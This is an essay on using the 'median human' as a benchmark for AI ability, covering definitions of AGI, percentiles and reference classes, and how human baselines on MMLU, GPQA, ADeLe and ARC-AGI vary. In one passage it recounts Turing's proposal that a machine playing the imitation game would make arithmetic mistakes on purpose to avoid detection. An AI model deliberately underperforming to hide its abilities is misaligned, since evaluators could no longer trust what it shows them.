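# The "median human" as a yardstick for AI ability, and the objections to it

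## What people mean by the median human, and why they use the comparison

The median human is an imaginary person used as a yardstick for artificial intelligence. At any given task, half of the other people in a population are better than the median human and half are worse. The best-known version of the comparison comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". AGI is a loose name for an AI system that is about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. Some people use "median human" to mean the exact middle of a ranking, and others just mean a typical person.

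Elizabeth Weil quoted Altman's sentence in her September 2023 profile of him, New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), as an example of his being tone-deaf, and added that many others "in the tech bubble" use the phrase. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* and Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI's Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023) both wrongly credit the New Yorker. The phrase is at least a year older than the profile. According to a written summary of *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022), a video posted by the venture capital firm Greylock in September 2022, Altman gave the investor Reid Hoffman much the same definition and said that the essential skill for such a system was learning to figure things out. IBTimes UK, relying on Business Insider, reports that Altman used the phrase on the Lex Fridman podcast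 in 2022. That is probably a mistake, since the Fridman episode that Weil quotes dates from March 2023.

Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the "median human" comparison "a bit offensive", IBTimes UK reported. Jon Lam, an artist who campaigns against AI companies' use of art, associated the phrase with eugenics and class prejudice. He complained that such language makes it easier not to care about the people AI puts out of work.

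The definition's two parts, the median human and the co-worker, are also in tension. Miessler, in *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, objected that the median IQ is 100, while a competent programmer, lawyer or scientist needs about 120. Roughly nine in ten people score below 120, so if Miessler is even approximately right, the median human is not the co-worker one would hire for skilled work. Altman himself has since called AGI a fuzzy concept for which he has several definitions, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI*.

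### Medians, means and baselines

People often say "average" when they are talking about the median, but the median and the mean can be far apart. If five people take a 20-question programming quiz and score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the median is the middle score, 3. The mean is 30 / 5 = 6, because one of the five is a trained programmer whose score of 20 raises it. An AI system that scores 5 beats four of the five people but is still below the mean. On an easy quiz, the mean can be lower than the median. With scores of 2, 17, 18, 19 and 19, the median is 18 and the mean is 15, so a system that scores 16 is above the mean but scores lower than four of the five people.

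Writers on AI do not always distinguish the median human from the average human. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a web page last updated in July 2026, defines AGI as performance at the level of an "average (median) human". *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "average human level" as the mark of weak AGI, one step below expert level.

Percentiles extend the idea of the median, which is the 50th percentile, to the whole ranking. A result's percentile is the percentage of the reference population that scores below it. The reference population is the group of people whose scores define the scale. If the five people in the first quiz are the reference population, the system with 5 points is at the 80th percentile.

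A human baseline is only the score that one sample of people got on a test that AI systems also take. Nobody can test a whole population, so the baseline has to stand in for it, and how well it does so depends on the sample. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. It lets developers choose the summary statistic, so readers have to check whether a human baseline of, say, 72 per cent is a mean or a median.

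Test designers also distinguish between norm-referenced scores, which compare a test-taker with others, as an IQ score does, and criterion-referenced scores, which compare a test-taker with a fixed standard, as a driving test does regardless of how well other candidates drive. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, observed that people have developed human tests for much the same two purposes, to distinguish between human beings or to judge whether someone is fit for a given task. Beating the median human is a norm-referenced result, and so is the claim, common in 2025 and 2026, that language models already outscore half of humanity on IQ tests. If half the population took a programming course next year, an unchanged AI system would rank lower against people at programming.

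### Older forms of the yardstick

The most famous test of machine intelligence uses an ordinary person as the judge. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning, compared with 50 per cent from guessing.

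The average person in that prediction is the judge, so the machine has to fool someone of ordinary shrewdness. Turing did not ask for a brilliant contestant either. In his sample answers, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its deadly accuracy would otherwise give it away.

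Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, wanted to replace this game with something closer to everyday life. In 2005 he proposed an "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs the programs can do. In his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nilsson picked examples such as dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor from a public list of more than 1,500 jobs.

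Nilsson also amended his test to require only that machines be able to do a job, whether or not any employer had automated it. He did so partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the making of buggy whips did. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up this version and proposed drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs, setting a vocational exam for each, and having machines sit the exams. For a lorry driver, the exam would be the written and practical parts of the US commercial licence test.

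MIRI noticed that Nilsson's employment test is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. The test requires a machine to meet each job's requirements (a criterion-referenced standard) across many jobs, which is much more than the median human can do. OpenAI's own 2018 charter is closer to Nilsson's test than to Altman's "median human". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

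Researchers at Google DeepMind turned the comparison into an explicit scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, grade an AI system by how it performs against people on each task and by how wide a range of tasks it can do at that level. Above a level 0 for systems without AI, such as a calculator, the performance levels are these:

| Level | Minimum performance |
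|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | On a par with a person who lacks the skill, or slightly better |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile (the median) among skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile among skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile among skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system counts as "Competent AGI" if it reaches level 2 on most cognitive tasks, which include learning new skills but exclude physical work. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of the time Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall.

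Morris and colleagues use "skilled" in the table to limit the comparison to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose one adult in ten can program. The median programmer is then at the 95th percentile of all adults, above the 90 per cent who cannot program and half of the 10 per cent who can. A system could therefore beat the median human at programming by a wide margin and still miss level 2.

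The qualifier about skill is easy to leave out. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the levels simply as the portion of "people" that a system outperforms. It also puts the superhuman level at more than 100 per cent of people, which is impossible. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, keeps the original wording.

Definitions of AGI that all sound like "human level" can also sit far apart on the scale. Morris and colleagues judge that the official definition in OpenAI's charter fits best at level 4, whereas Altman's informal one, a median co-worker, would reach level 2 at most.

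### The case for comparing AI with an ordinary person

People use the median human as a yardstick partly because nearly everyone has some idea of what an ordinary person can do. A score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI systems, means little to someone who has never seen the questions. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, the blogger amistrongeryet concedes that "human-level intelligence" has proved hard to define, but argues for still asking when computers will reach it because the answer affects how to prepare.

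People mostly need to prepare for a change in work, and the median human is arguably the right yardstick for that. Most jobs go to people of ordinary ability in their trade. An employer who can get that ability from a machine doesn't need one that rivals the best in the field. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* reports that Altman believed AI would take over average services first, while human experts stayed ahead in their own fields. Morris and colleagues likewise think that Competent AGI, not only the higher levels, may bring rapid social change.

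But this argument supports comparing a machine with the median worker in the job it might do, such as the median bookkeeper, rather than with the median adult. More fundamentally, Davis doubts that measuring an AI system's human-level abilities helps predict how useful it will be. He suggests such measurements may be irrelevant because a new technology often transforms the whole process in which people used to work instead of taking one person's place. He is right that a machine can transform a trade without matching anyone in it, but if a system does match the typical worker across the tasks of a job, that is fairly direct evidence that the job can be automated, even if law, cost or custom delays it.

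The comparison is also attractive because it mostly avoids the need for a theory of intelligence. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he replaced it with the imitation game. Morris and colleagues follow him in grading what systems can do, regardless of what goes on inside them. With a test, a group of people and the scores, a researcher can establish that a system outscored half the group without first settling whether it understands anything or is conscious. Deciding which tests count as tests of intelligence still takes some theory, but people who disagree about the nature of mind can at least agree on who scored higher.

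Comparing AI with the median human also avoids holding machines to a standard that most people could not meet. Turing quotes a Professor Jefferson, who said in 1949 that he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Few people have ever composed a concerto. Researchers set a similarly high standard with chess. According to MIRI, the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Machines later beat the best players in the world, but in 2013 MIRI still thought AGI was several decades away.

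Computer scientists call what tends to happen next the "AI effect", which Larry Tesler summed up by saying that AI is anything that has not been done yet. A standard fixed in advance at the middle of the human range is harder to move in this way. It is also a reminder that human ability is uneven. MIRI points out that any particular person is bad or mediocre at most things and excels at only a handful.

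### Which people, at what, and under what conditions

Anyone who calls an AI system better than the median human still has three questions to answer. The first is which people are in the ranking. The candidates include all living humans, the skilled adults of Morris and colleagues, and the "well-educated adult" of *A Definition of AGI* (2025). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing adults with at least an upper secondary education. The same score can be above the median of one of these groups and below that of another.

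A comparison with the median human also depends on the task. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays better than any human but is not competent at anything else, so the claim that it beats the median human is true only of Go.

The median human score depends on the conditions of the test, which are easy to overlook. People do better with more time, the right tools, or a reason to try hard, so a median from hurried volunteers is a lower bar than one from the same volunteers given more time. Readers can seldom check these conditions from published results. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of the 49 states a time limit for the people who took the test.

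## Which people are counted

A percentile depends on the group as well as the score, so anyone who compares AI with the median human has to choose a group. Nineteenth-century philosophers faced the same difficulty when they tried to say how likely something was to happen to a particular person.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn, whose *The Logic of Chance* first appeared in 1866, imagined an Englishman called John Smith who has tuberculosis and is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, so Smith's chance of doing well is 10 per cent if he is classed as an Englishman and 90 per cent if he is classed as a tuberculosis patient. He also belongs to many other classes with their own statistics, and his doctor cannot work out which to use from the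 figures alone.

The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who have moved to Madeira. But if nobody has counted enough of them, this rule doesn't determine which of the two wider classes to use, because neither contains the other. If the doctor keeps narrowing the class, Smith ends up as its only member.

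Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects people who define probability as a physical tendency or a reasonable degree of belief, as well as those who define it as a frequency, unless their theories give no guidance about which numbers to use. He concluded that a probability is always relative to some class or condition, so there is no single true chance of recovery missing from the statistics. The doctor still has to decide which relative probability to act on.

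Statistics can help a little with that decision. According to a University of Kent blog, the legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested in 2009 that lawyers choose between reference classes as statisticians choose between models, with a formula that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the problem is smaller for predictions about many individual cases at once, although statistics still cannot settle it for one individual.

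Both ideas need an outcome to predict. Smith will either recover or not, so a doctor can learn over many patients which classes give better forecasts. A claim about the median human has no such outcome to check. If an AI system outscores two thirds of adults and a tenth of accountants, no later event will show which comparison was right. Reichenbach's rule doesn't help either, because it chooses among classes that Smith belongs to, and an AI system doesn't belong to any of the groups of people it might be compared with. The purpose of the comparison can determine which group to use.

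### One score, five percentiles

Taken literally, the median human is the middle person among everyone alive, including infants. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, so this is a low standard on most written tests. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the whole world population as their reference, but they acknowledge that including babies and people with age-related cognitive decline may make "human level" easier for AI to reach. Leaving out children raises the median, and it rises further if adults who never finished secondary school are also left out, as researchers at Google DeepMind propose. In practice, researchers who want human scores quickly often pay online workers to take the tests, and those who want a higher standard use trained professionals.

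Suppose that all 1,000 people in a village sit a bookkeeping exam on which an AI system scores 60 out of 100. The village has 250 children, 400 adults who did not finish secondary school and 350 who did. Fifty of those 350 are trained bookkeepers, and 40 of the adults do paid online work. The results might look like this:

| Group | People | Number scoring below 60 | The system's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
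| Everyone | 1,000 | 754 | 75th |
| All adults | 750 | 504 | 67th |
| Paid online workers | 40 | 22 | 55th |
| Adults who finished secondary school | 350 | 154 | 44th |
| Trained bookkeepers | 50 | 4 | 8th |

The system is better than the median villager, the median adult and the median online worker. It is worse than the median adult who finished school, and much worse than the median bookkeeper.

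### The baselines for MMLU and GPQA

Real baselines differ by as much as these invented ones. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent on average. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5 per cent, about what people would get if they knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest.

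Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8 per cent without giving the test to a group of experts. They used the 95th-percentile scores from the real exams that supplied the questions, such as about 87 per cent on the US medical licensing exams, and made an educated guess where they could find no figure. Their "expert" would therefore have to score near the top in law, medicine, physics and every other subject on the test, and probably no such person exists.

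The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, scored 43.9 per cent, 9 points above the online workers and 46 points below the estimated experts. A journalist could have reported either that it had passed human level or that it was far below it. Models have since passed both marks. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium reported, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that models score more than 90 per cent.

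GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a lower human baseline, although the people tested were much more educated. Its "non-experts" have or are working towards doctorates in other fields, so they are far from the median adult. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection of published human baselines lists 21.9 per cent for these non-experts and 81.2 per cent for experts in the right field on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 especially hard questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 34 and 65 per cent, probably for the full set of questions.

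The wide gap between experts and non-experts on GPQA Diamond is partly due to how its makers chose the questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a question qualified only if the experts who checked it answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. This favoured questions on which those particular experts did well and those particular non-experts did badly, which may be why the non-experts scored below the 25 per cent that guessing would earn. OpenAI later recruited other experts with doctorates, who scored 69.7 per cent, more than 11 points below the original experts.

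That difference is large enough to change whether a model outperforms the experts. OpenAI's o1 scored 73.2 per cent in Vals AI's tests, better than one group of experts and worse than the other. By September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 95.45 per cent, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models because it no longer distinguished between them.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also tried to place human groups and AI models on a single scale. It used a statistical method that can rank models even if they have taken different tests, and treated each group of people as another model. On technical and scientific tests, the groups ranked in the expected order, with "average humans" at 0.55, "skilled generalists" at 1.54 and "domain experts" at 2.54. But when the lab included tests of common sense, the average humans ranked above the experts. The average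 humans had mostly taken tests that are easy for people but were long hard for AI, while the generalists had taken almost only difficult science tests.

The lab's labels also cover very different people. Its average humans include the Mechanical Turk workers who scored 34.5 per cent on MMLU, and others who scored 88.4 per cent on a science test after showing that they had finished high school and could answer some practice questions. On a competition mathematics test, one computer science PhD student, who scored 40 per cent, represents all skilled generalists, and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90 per cent, represents the top performers.

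### How far populations differ

Even good samples of ordinary adults would give different medians in different countries. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65, and its 2023 round covered 31 countries and economies. The average literacy score was 296 points in Finland and 218 in Chile. The OECD divides most of the scale into levels 50 points wide, which puts the average Finn at Level 3 and the average Chilean at Level 1. A system that scored 250 would be well above the average adult in Chile but well below the average adult in Finland. Neither India nor China took part, and the survey covers few poor countries, so the worldwide range is probably wider.

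Much of what psychologists know about human performance comes from studying a narrow part of the population. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), called psychology's usual subjects WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and reported that 96 per cent of psychological samples came from countries with 12 per cent of the world's population. Romero and colleagues think the problem is worse in AI research, where the human sample is often whoever is easiest to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. Such samples probably overstate how well humanity as a whole would do on school-like tests.

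The choice of people also matters on questions about manners, morals or humour, because someone has to write the answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 online workers questions from nine tests of this kind. On average, the workers agreed with the official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They gave the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the answer key labels it unsupportive. An AI system that gets full marks on such a test has matched the judgement of the people who wrote the key, while the typical person scores poorly for disagreeing with them.

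### Rating questions by how many people could answer them

Romero and colleagues want to keep people as the yardstick but replace each test's own sample with the world's population. They measure how hard a question is by the share of all people who would answer it correctly. Their method builds on ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of scales that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

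ADeLe describes a question by what it demands, regardless of who answers it. Its written rubrics cover 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences, and "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need. A language model uses them to give the question a level from 0 to 5 or more for each demand. In one classic puzzle, a girl leaves her marble in a basket, someone moves it while she is away, and the test-taker must say where she will look for it. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions, and on a sample of them its ratings agreed well with the consensus of human raters.

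The ADeLe Team prefers levels fixed in advance because scales derived statistically from a set of test-takers shift when the set changes. If all the AI models of one generation have an ability, or all lack it, that ability explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis misses it. New models arrive every few months, while the structure of human abilities is very stable.

Zhou and colleagues also wanted a level to mean the same thing on every scale, so they tied each level to the share of people who could reach it. They started with knowledge, where levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They used figures such as the OECD's on how many people reach each stage, and judged that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a hundred at level 3. They then extended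 this rule of thumb to the other scales.

Romero and colleagues set out to check it. They define the level of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world population that would answer correctly, and B, the base, is the factor by which that share falls from one level to the next. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer has level 0. If half the world can answer it, the level is about 0.3, because 10 to the power of −0.3 is about 0.5. If one person in ten can, the level is 1, and if one in a hundred can, it is 2. Assuming that people who can answer harder questions can also answer easier ones, the median human's limit is at 0.3, close to the bottom of a scale that runs to 5. Nearly all of the scale separates abilities that most people do not have.

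In other places Romero and colleagues use L = −log_B(p/√B), which adds half a level to every result. A question that half the world answers correctly then scores 0.8, and one that a tenth answers correctly scores 1.5. The shifted form is close to a stricter definition by Zhou and colleagues, which requires at least 95 per cent of samples of 10^l people to contain someone who can answer a level l question correctly. For samples of 100 people, that takes a success rate of about 3 per cent, and the shifted formula puts such a question at level 2. Adding a constant does not change how questions rank by difficulty, but readers can easily misjudge what a level means. At level 2, about one person in ten succeeds by the rule of thumb, one in 32 by the shifted formula and one in 100 by the plain one.

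Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues therefore started from five existing sources of human results and used only questions that need no pictures:

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | Schoolchildren aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Mostly students; in the main sample, mean age 26 and about three quarters in the US | 25 |
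| UK Biobank | Adults in the UK who joined the study at 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

They then asked five language models to estimate what share of people worldwide would answer each question correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and so on. Each prompt included the question, a description of the test and the people who took it, and their success rate. One PISA question, for example, gives a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and asks for his walking speed. Nineteen per cent of the 15-year-olds tested solved it, which would make it level 0.72 if the same share of all people could solve it. If a language model estimated that only 8 per cent of all people could, the level would rise to 1.1.

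Romero and colleagues tested whether language models can make this kind of adjustment in cases where the answer was known. They gave the models the results of part of a sample, such as the women, the younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked for the success rate of the whole sample. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. It was 9 to 11 points on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

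Those errors should be compared with the errors from making no adjustment. Using the subgroup's own score as the estimate for the whole sample gives an average error of 6.8 points on ICAR, which the language models cut roughly in half. On TIMSS, the adjustment did more harm than good. The unadjusted scores were off by 12.9 points, and two of the five models did slightly better than that while three did worse. The unadjusted scores also better reflected which questions were harder, correlating at 0.83 with the true rates, against 0.53 to 0.71 for the models.

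The language models also did worst for countries that their training text probably represents less well. In one cluster of countries, which includes the US, England and Australia, their TIMSS estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the true rates. In another, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. Romero and colleagues attribute this gap to the training text, which is closest to the culture of English-speaking countries. If they are right, the method brings back some of the WEIRD bias it is supposed to remove.

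Estimating a whole sample's scores from part of it is also easier than estimating the world's scores from the sample. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the sample's actual scores by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34. The two models' estimates must therefore have differed from each other by about 17 points or more on average. At least one model was far off, and there are no worldwide results to show which.

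An error of a given size in the estimated success rate changes the level more on hard questions. If the true rate is 50 per cent and the estimate is 46, the level moves from 0.30 to 0.34. If the true rate is 5 per cent and the estimate is 1, also a four-point error, the level moves from 1.3 to 2.

### Are the steps the same size?

Romero and colleagues used their world estimates to test whether each ADeLe level really stands for a tenfold fall in the number of people who succeed. For each kind of demand, they kept the questions on which no other demand had a higher level. They averaged the estimated difficulty of the questions at each level and fitted a straight line through the averages. The slope of the line gives the base, and a slope of 1 would mean the expected base of 10. These are some of the results:

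| Demand | Fitted base | How many times fewer people succeed at level 3 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Assumed in ADeLe* | *10* | *100* |
| Volume | 32 | 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 300 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 3 |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | 2.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 1.6 |

With the original levels, a system at level 3 for both attention and comprehension would look equally impressive on each, even though far fewer people could match it on attention. Romero and colleagues want to correct this by giving each scale its own base. After the correction, they find that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in its other abilities. They consider knowledge and metacognition close enough to the original assumption to leave unchanged, although using a base of 5.1 instead of 10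 makes a fourfold difference over two levels. The line for understanding other people's minds slopes the wrong way, probably because there were too few hard questions.

All of the bases depend on the language models' guesses about the world. Comprehension may have a low base because people everywhere cope well with difficult texts, or because the models underestimate how hard people find such texts.

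### A solution or a convention?

Romero and colleagues compare their choice of the world population to the choice of a unit of length. The average human foot could be used as a unit to measure particular people's feet, and then other objects, without any circularity. Similarly, once the scale exists, any group or AI system can be placed on it. The 15-year-olds in PISA, for example, might score above the world population in metacognition and below it in everyday knowledge.

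This settles the reference class problem by convention. I don't consider that a flaw, because Hájek's argument leaves little hope of settling it any other way.

If every percentile is relative to some group, people can at least agree to use the same group. Two laboratories would then no longer report opposite results because one had tested students and the other Mechanical Turk workers.

But changing the population can change which of two questions is harder, whereas changing from feet to metres multiplies every length by the same number and keeps their order. No single conversion factor can therefore turn a world scale into a Finnish one. In India, a question about cricket is probably easier than one about ice hockey, and in Finland it is probably harder. The same seems true of school subjects to some extent, since single countries' success rates on TIMSS questions have an average correlation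 of only 0.83 with the overall rates.

The metre also had a physical standard. Surveyors measured the Earth to define it, and for many years a metal bar near Paris served as the reference for other rulers. The equivalent for the median human would be test results from a representative sample of humanity, but for now language models' guesses are used instead. More testing could replace those guesses, but people would still have to decide which group matters for their own purposes. An employer who learns that one person in a hundred could match a system's knowledge of accounting also needs to know how many of the job's applicants could.

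## How the people are tested

The human score depends on how people are tested as well as on which people are counted. *HumanVQA* describes an experiment that varied only the test conditions. A hundred people recruited online answered questions about pictures by choosing between two answers. Some pictures appeared for 80 milliseconds, and others stayed on the screen until the participant moved on. The question sometimes came before the picture and sometimes after it.

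Participants were right 81 per cent of the time when they saw the question first and could look for as long as they liked, but 67 per cent of the time when they had only a glimpse and saw the question afterwards. Thirteen of 20 AI models did better than people who had a glimpse, but only six did better than those who had the question first and unlimited time.

An 80-millisecond glimpse would be an unrealistic baseline for human ability, but less drastic changes also affected scores. Among participants with unlimited time, seeing the question first added 5 points. When the researchers restored the original answer options (up to five) on some questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, partly because guesses were less likely to be right. One test has questions about small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 99 per cent, but the participants scored only 61 per cent under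 the best conditions. They could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens.

Human baselines also differ in the pay, practice, tools and number of attempts participants get, and in whether the published figure is an average, one person's best score or a group's combined result. All of these differences have affected the human scores on ARC-AGI, which range from 48 to 100 per cent.

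### ARC-AGI-1: 98 per cent or 64 per cent

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 as a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as every object falling to the bottom, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and only a perfect answer counts. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge.

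The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has two well-known human scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people tried the 100 private puzzles used to score competition entries. One solved 97 and the other 98, and together they solved all 100. The report doesn't describe them, but they were probably well above average. Chollet's team later wrote that people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution" could solve over 97 per cent.

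The other score comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 946 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Each worker got five puzzles at random, so about ten people tried each puzzle. The workers solved 64.2 per cent on average. The two scores come from different puzzles, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since the public puzzles have generally turned out to be easier than the private ones.

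The number of attempts explains a little of it. Workers solved 64.2 per cent of the puzzles within three attempts, 60.2 per cent within two and 47.8 per cent on the first. AI systems get two attempts under the ARC-AGI rules, so 60.2 per cent is the fairer comparison. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the competition, nevertheless listed 64.2 per cent in a table that it described as allowing two attempts throughout.

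Extra attempts also helped people more than they helped the AI systems of the time. One of the best, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 38.5 per cent of the puzzles with one attempt and 42 per cent with two. It trailed the average worker by 9 percentage points with one attempt and by 18 with two. The workers learned after each attempt whether they had been right, and many used the second attempt to correct a mistake.

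The workers had little financial reason to try hard. They received $10 for a session of about half an hour, plus another $1 if they had solved one puzzle, chosen at random from their five, and described the solution adequately. Solving each puzzle was therefore worth about 20 cents on average. About a third of the workers solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none.

About a quarter of the workers left incomplete results, often because they had dropped out. To estimate how much this could matter, LeGris and colleagues calculated the average with the missing results counted first as failures (55.9 per cent) and then as successes (68.9 per cent). They considered both extremes unrealistic, since people may leave because of boredom or a technical fault as well as the difficulty of the puzzles.

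The workers also had little practice. They watched animated instructions, solved one fairly easy puzzle and passed a short quiz on the rules. Many AI systems that compete on ARC-AGI have trained far more. Chollet and colleagues mention a collection of 400,000 similar puzzles that developers can train on. But people bring a lifetime of experience with objects and shapes, so it is hard to say how much practice would make the comparison fair.

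LeGris and colleagues also found a third human score, 98.8 per cent, which looks like the 98 per cent but measures something different. This pooled score is the share of puzzles that at least one worker solved within three attempts. It rises as the group grows, even if no individual gets any better. Pooling raises machines' scores too. In the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, the best program solved 20 per cent of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49 per cent.

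AI systems passed the workers' average long before they came close to the two early testers' scores. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on a similar set of hidden puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's model of that name in July 2026, which falls between the two testers' scores. Depending on the baseline, AI reached human level on ARC-AGI-1 either in 2024 or about a year and a half later.

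### ARC-AGI-2: from 53 to 100 per cent

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and this time it organised its own human tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people worked on candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions in a conference room. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids. About two thirds of the puzzles have one test grid, and the rest have two or more.

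At least six figures from these sessions have served as the human score:

| Human score | What it counts | An AI system that has passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles in the final evaluation sets that at least two people solved | None by July 2026 |
| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged puzzle by puzzle | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% (February 2026) |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test grids, all pooled together | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
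| 62% | Successful attempts at all the candidate test grids, including rejected ones | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| 60% | The "average" that ARC Prize published at the launch | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| About 53% | An outside estimate of the average on the hidden puzzles used to rank AI systems | Gemini 3 Pro with extra software, 54% (late 2025) |

The human score of 100 per cent was guaranteed in advance, because Chollet and colleagues kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. No single participant scored 100 per cent or took the whole test. On average, each tried 33 test grids.

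ARC Prize's rule shows that people can solve the puzzles, but some puzzles may have passed by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a certain puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that none of them succeeds is (8/9)^9, or about 35 per cent, and the chance that exactly one does is about 39 per cent. In the remaining 26 per cent of cases, two or more succeed and the puzzle stays in the test. The test can therefore include puzzles that the median human would fail, even though "humans" are said to solve all of them.

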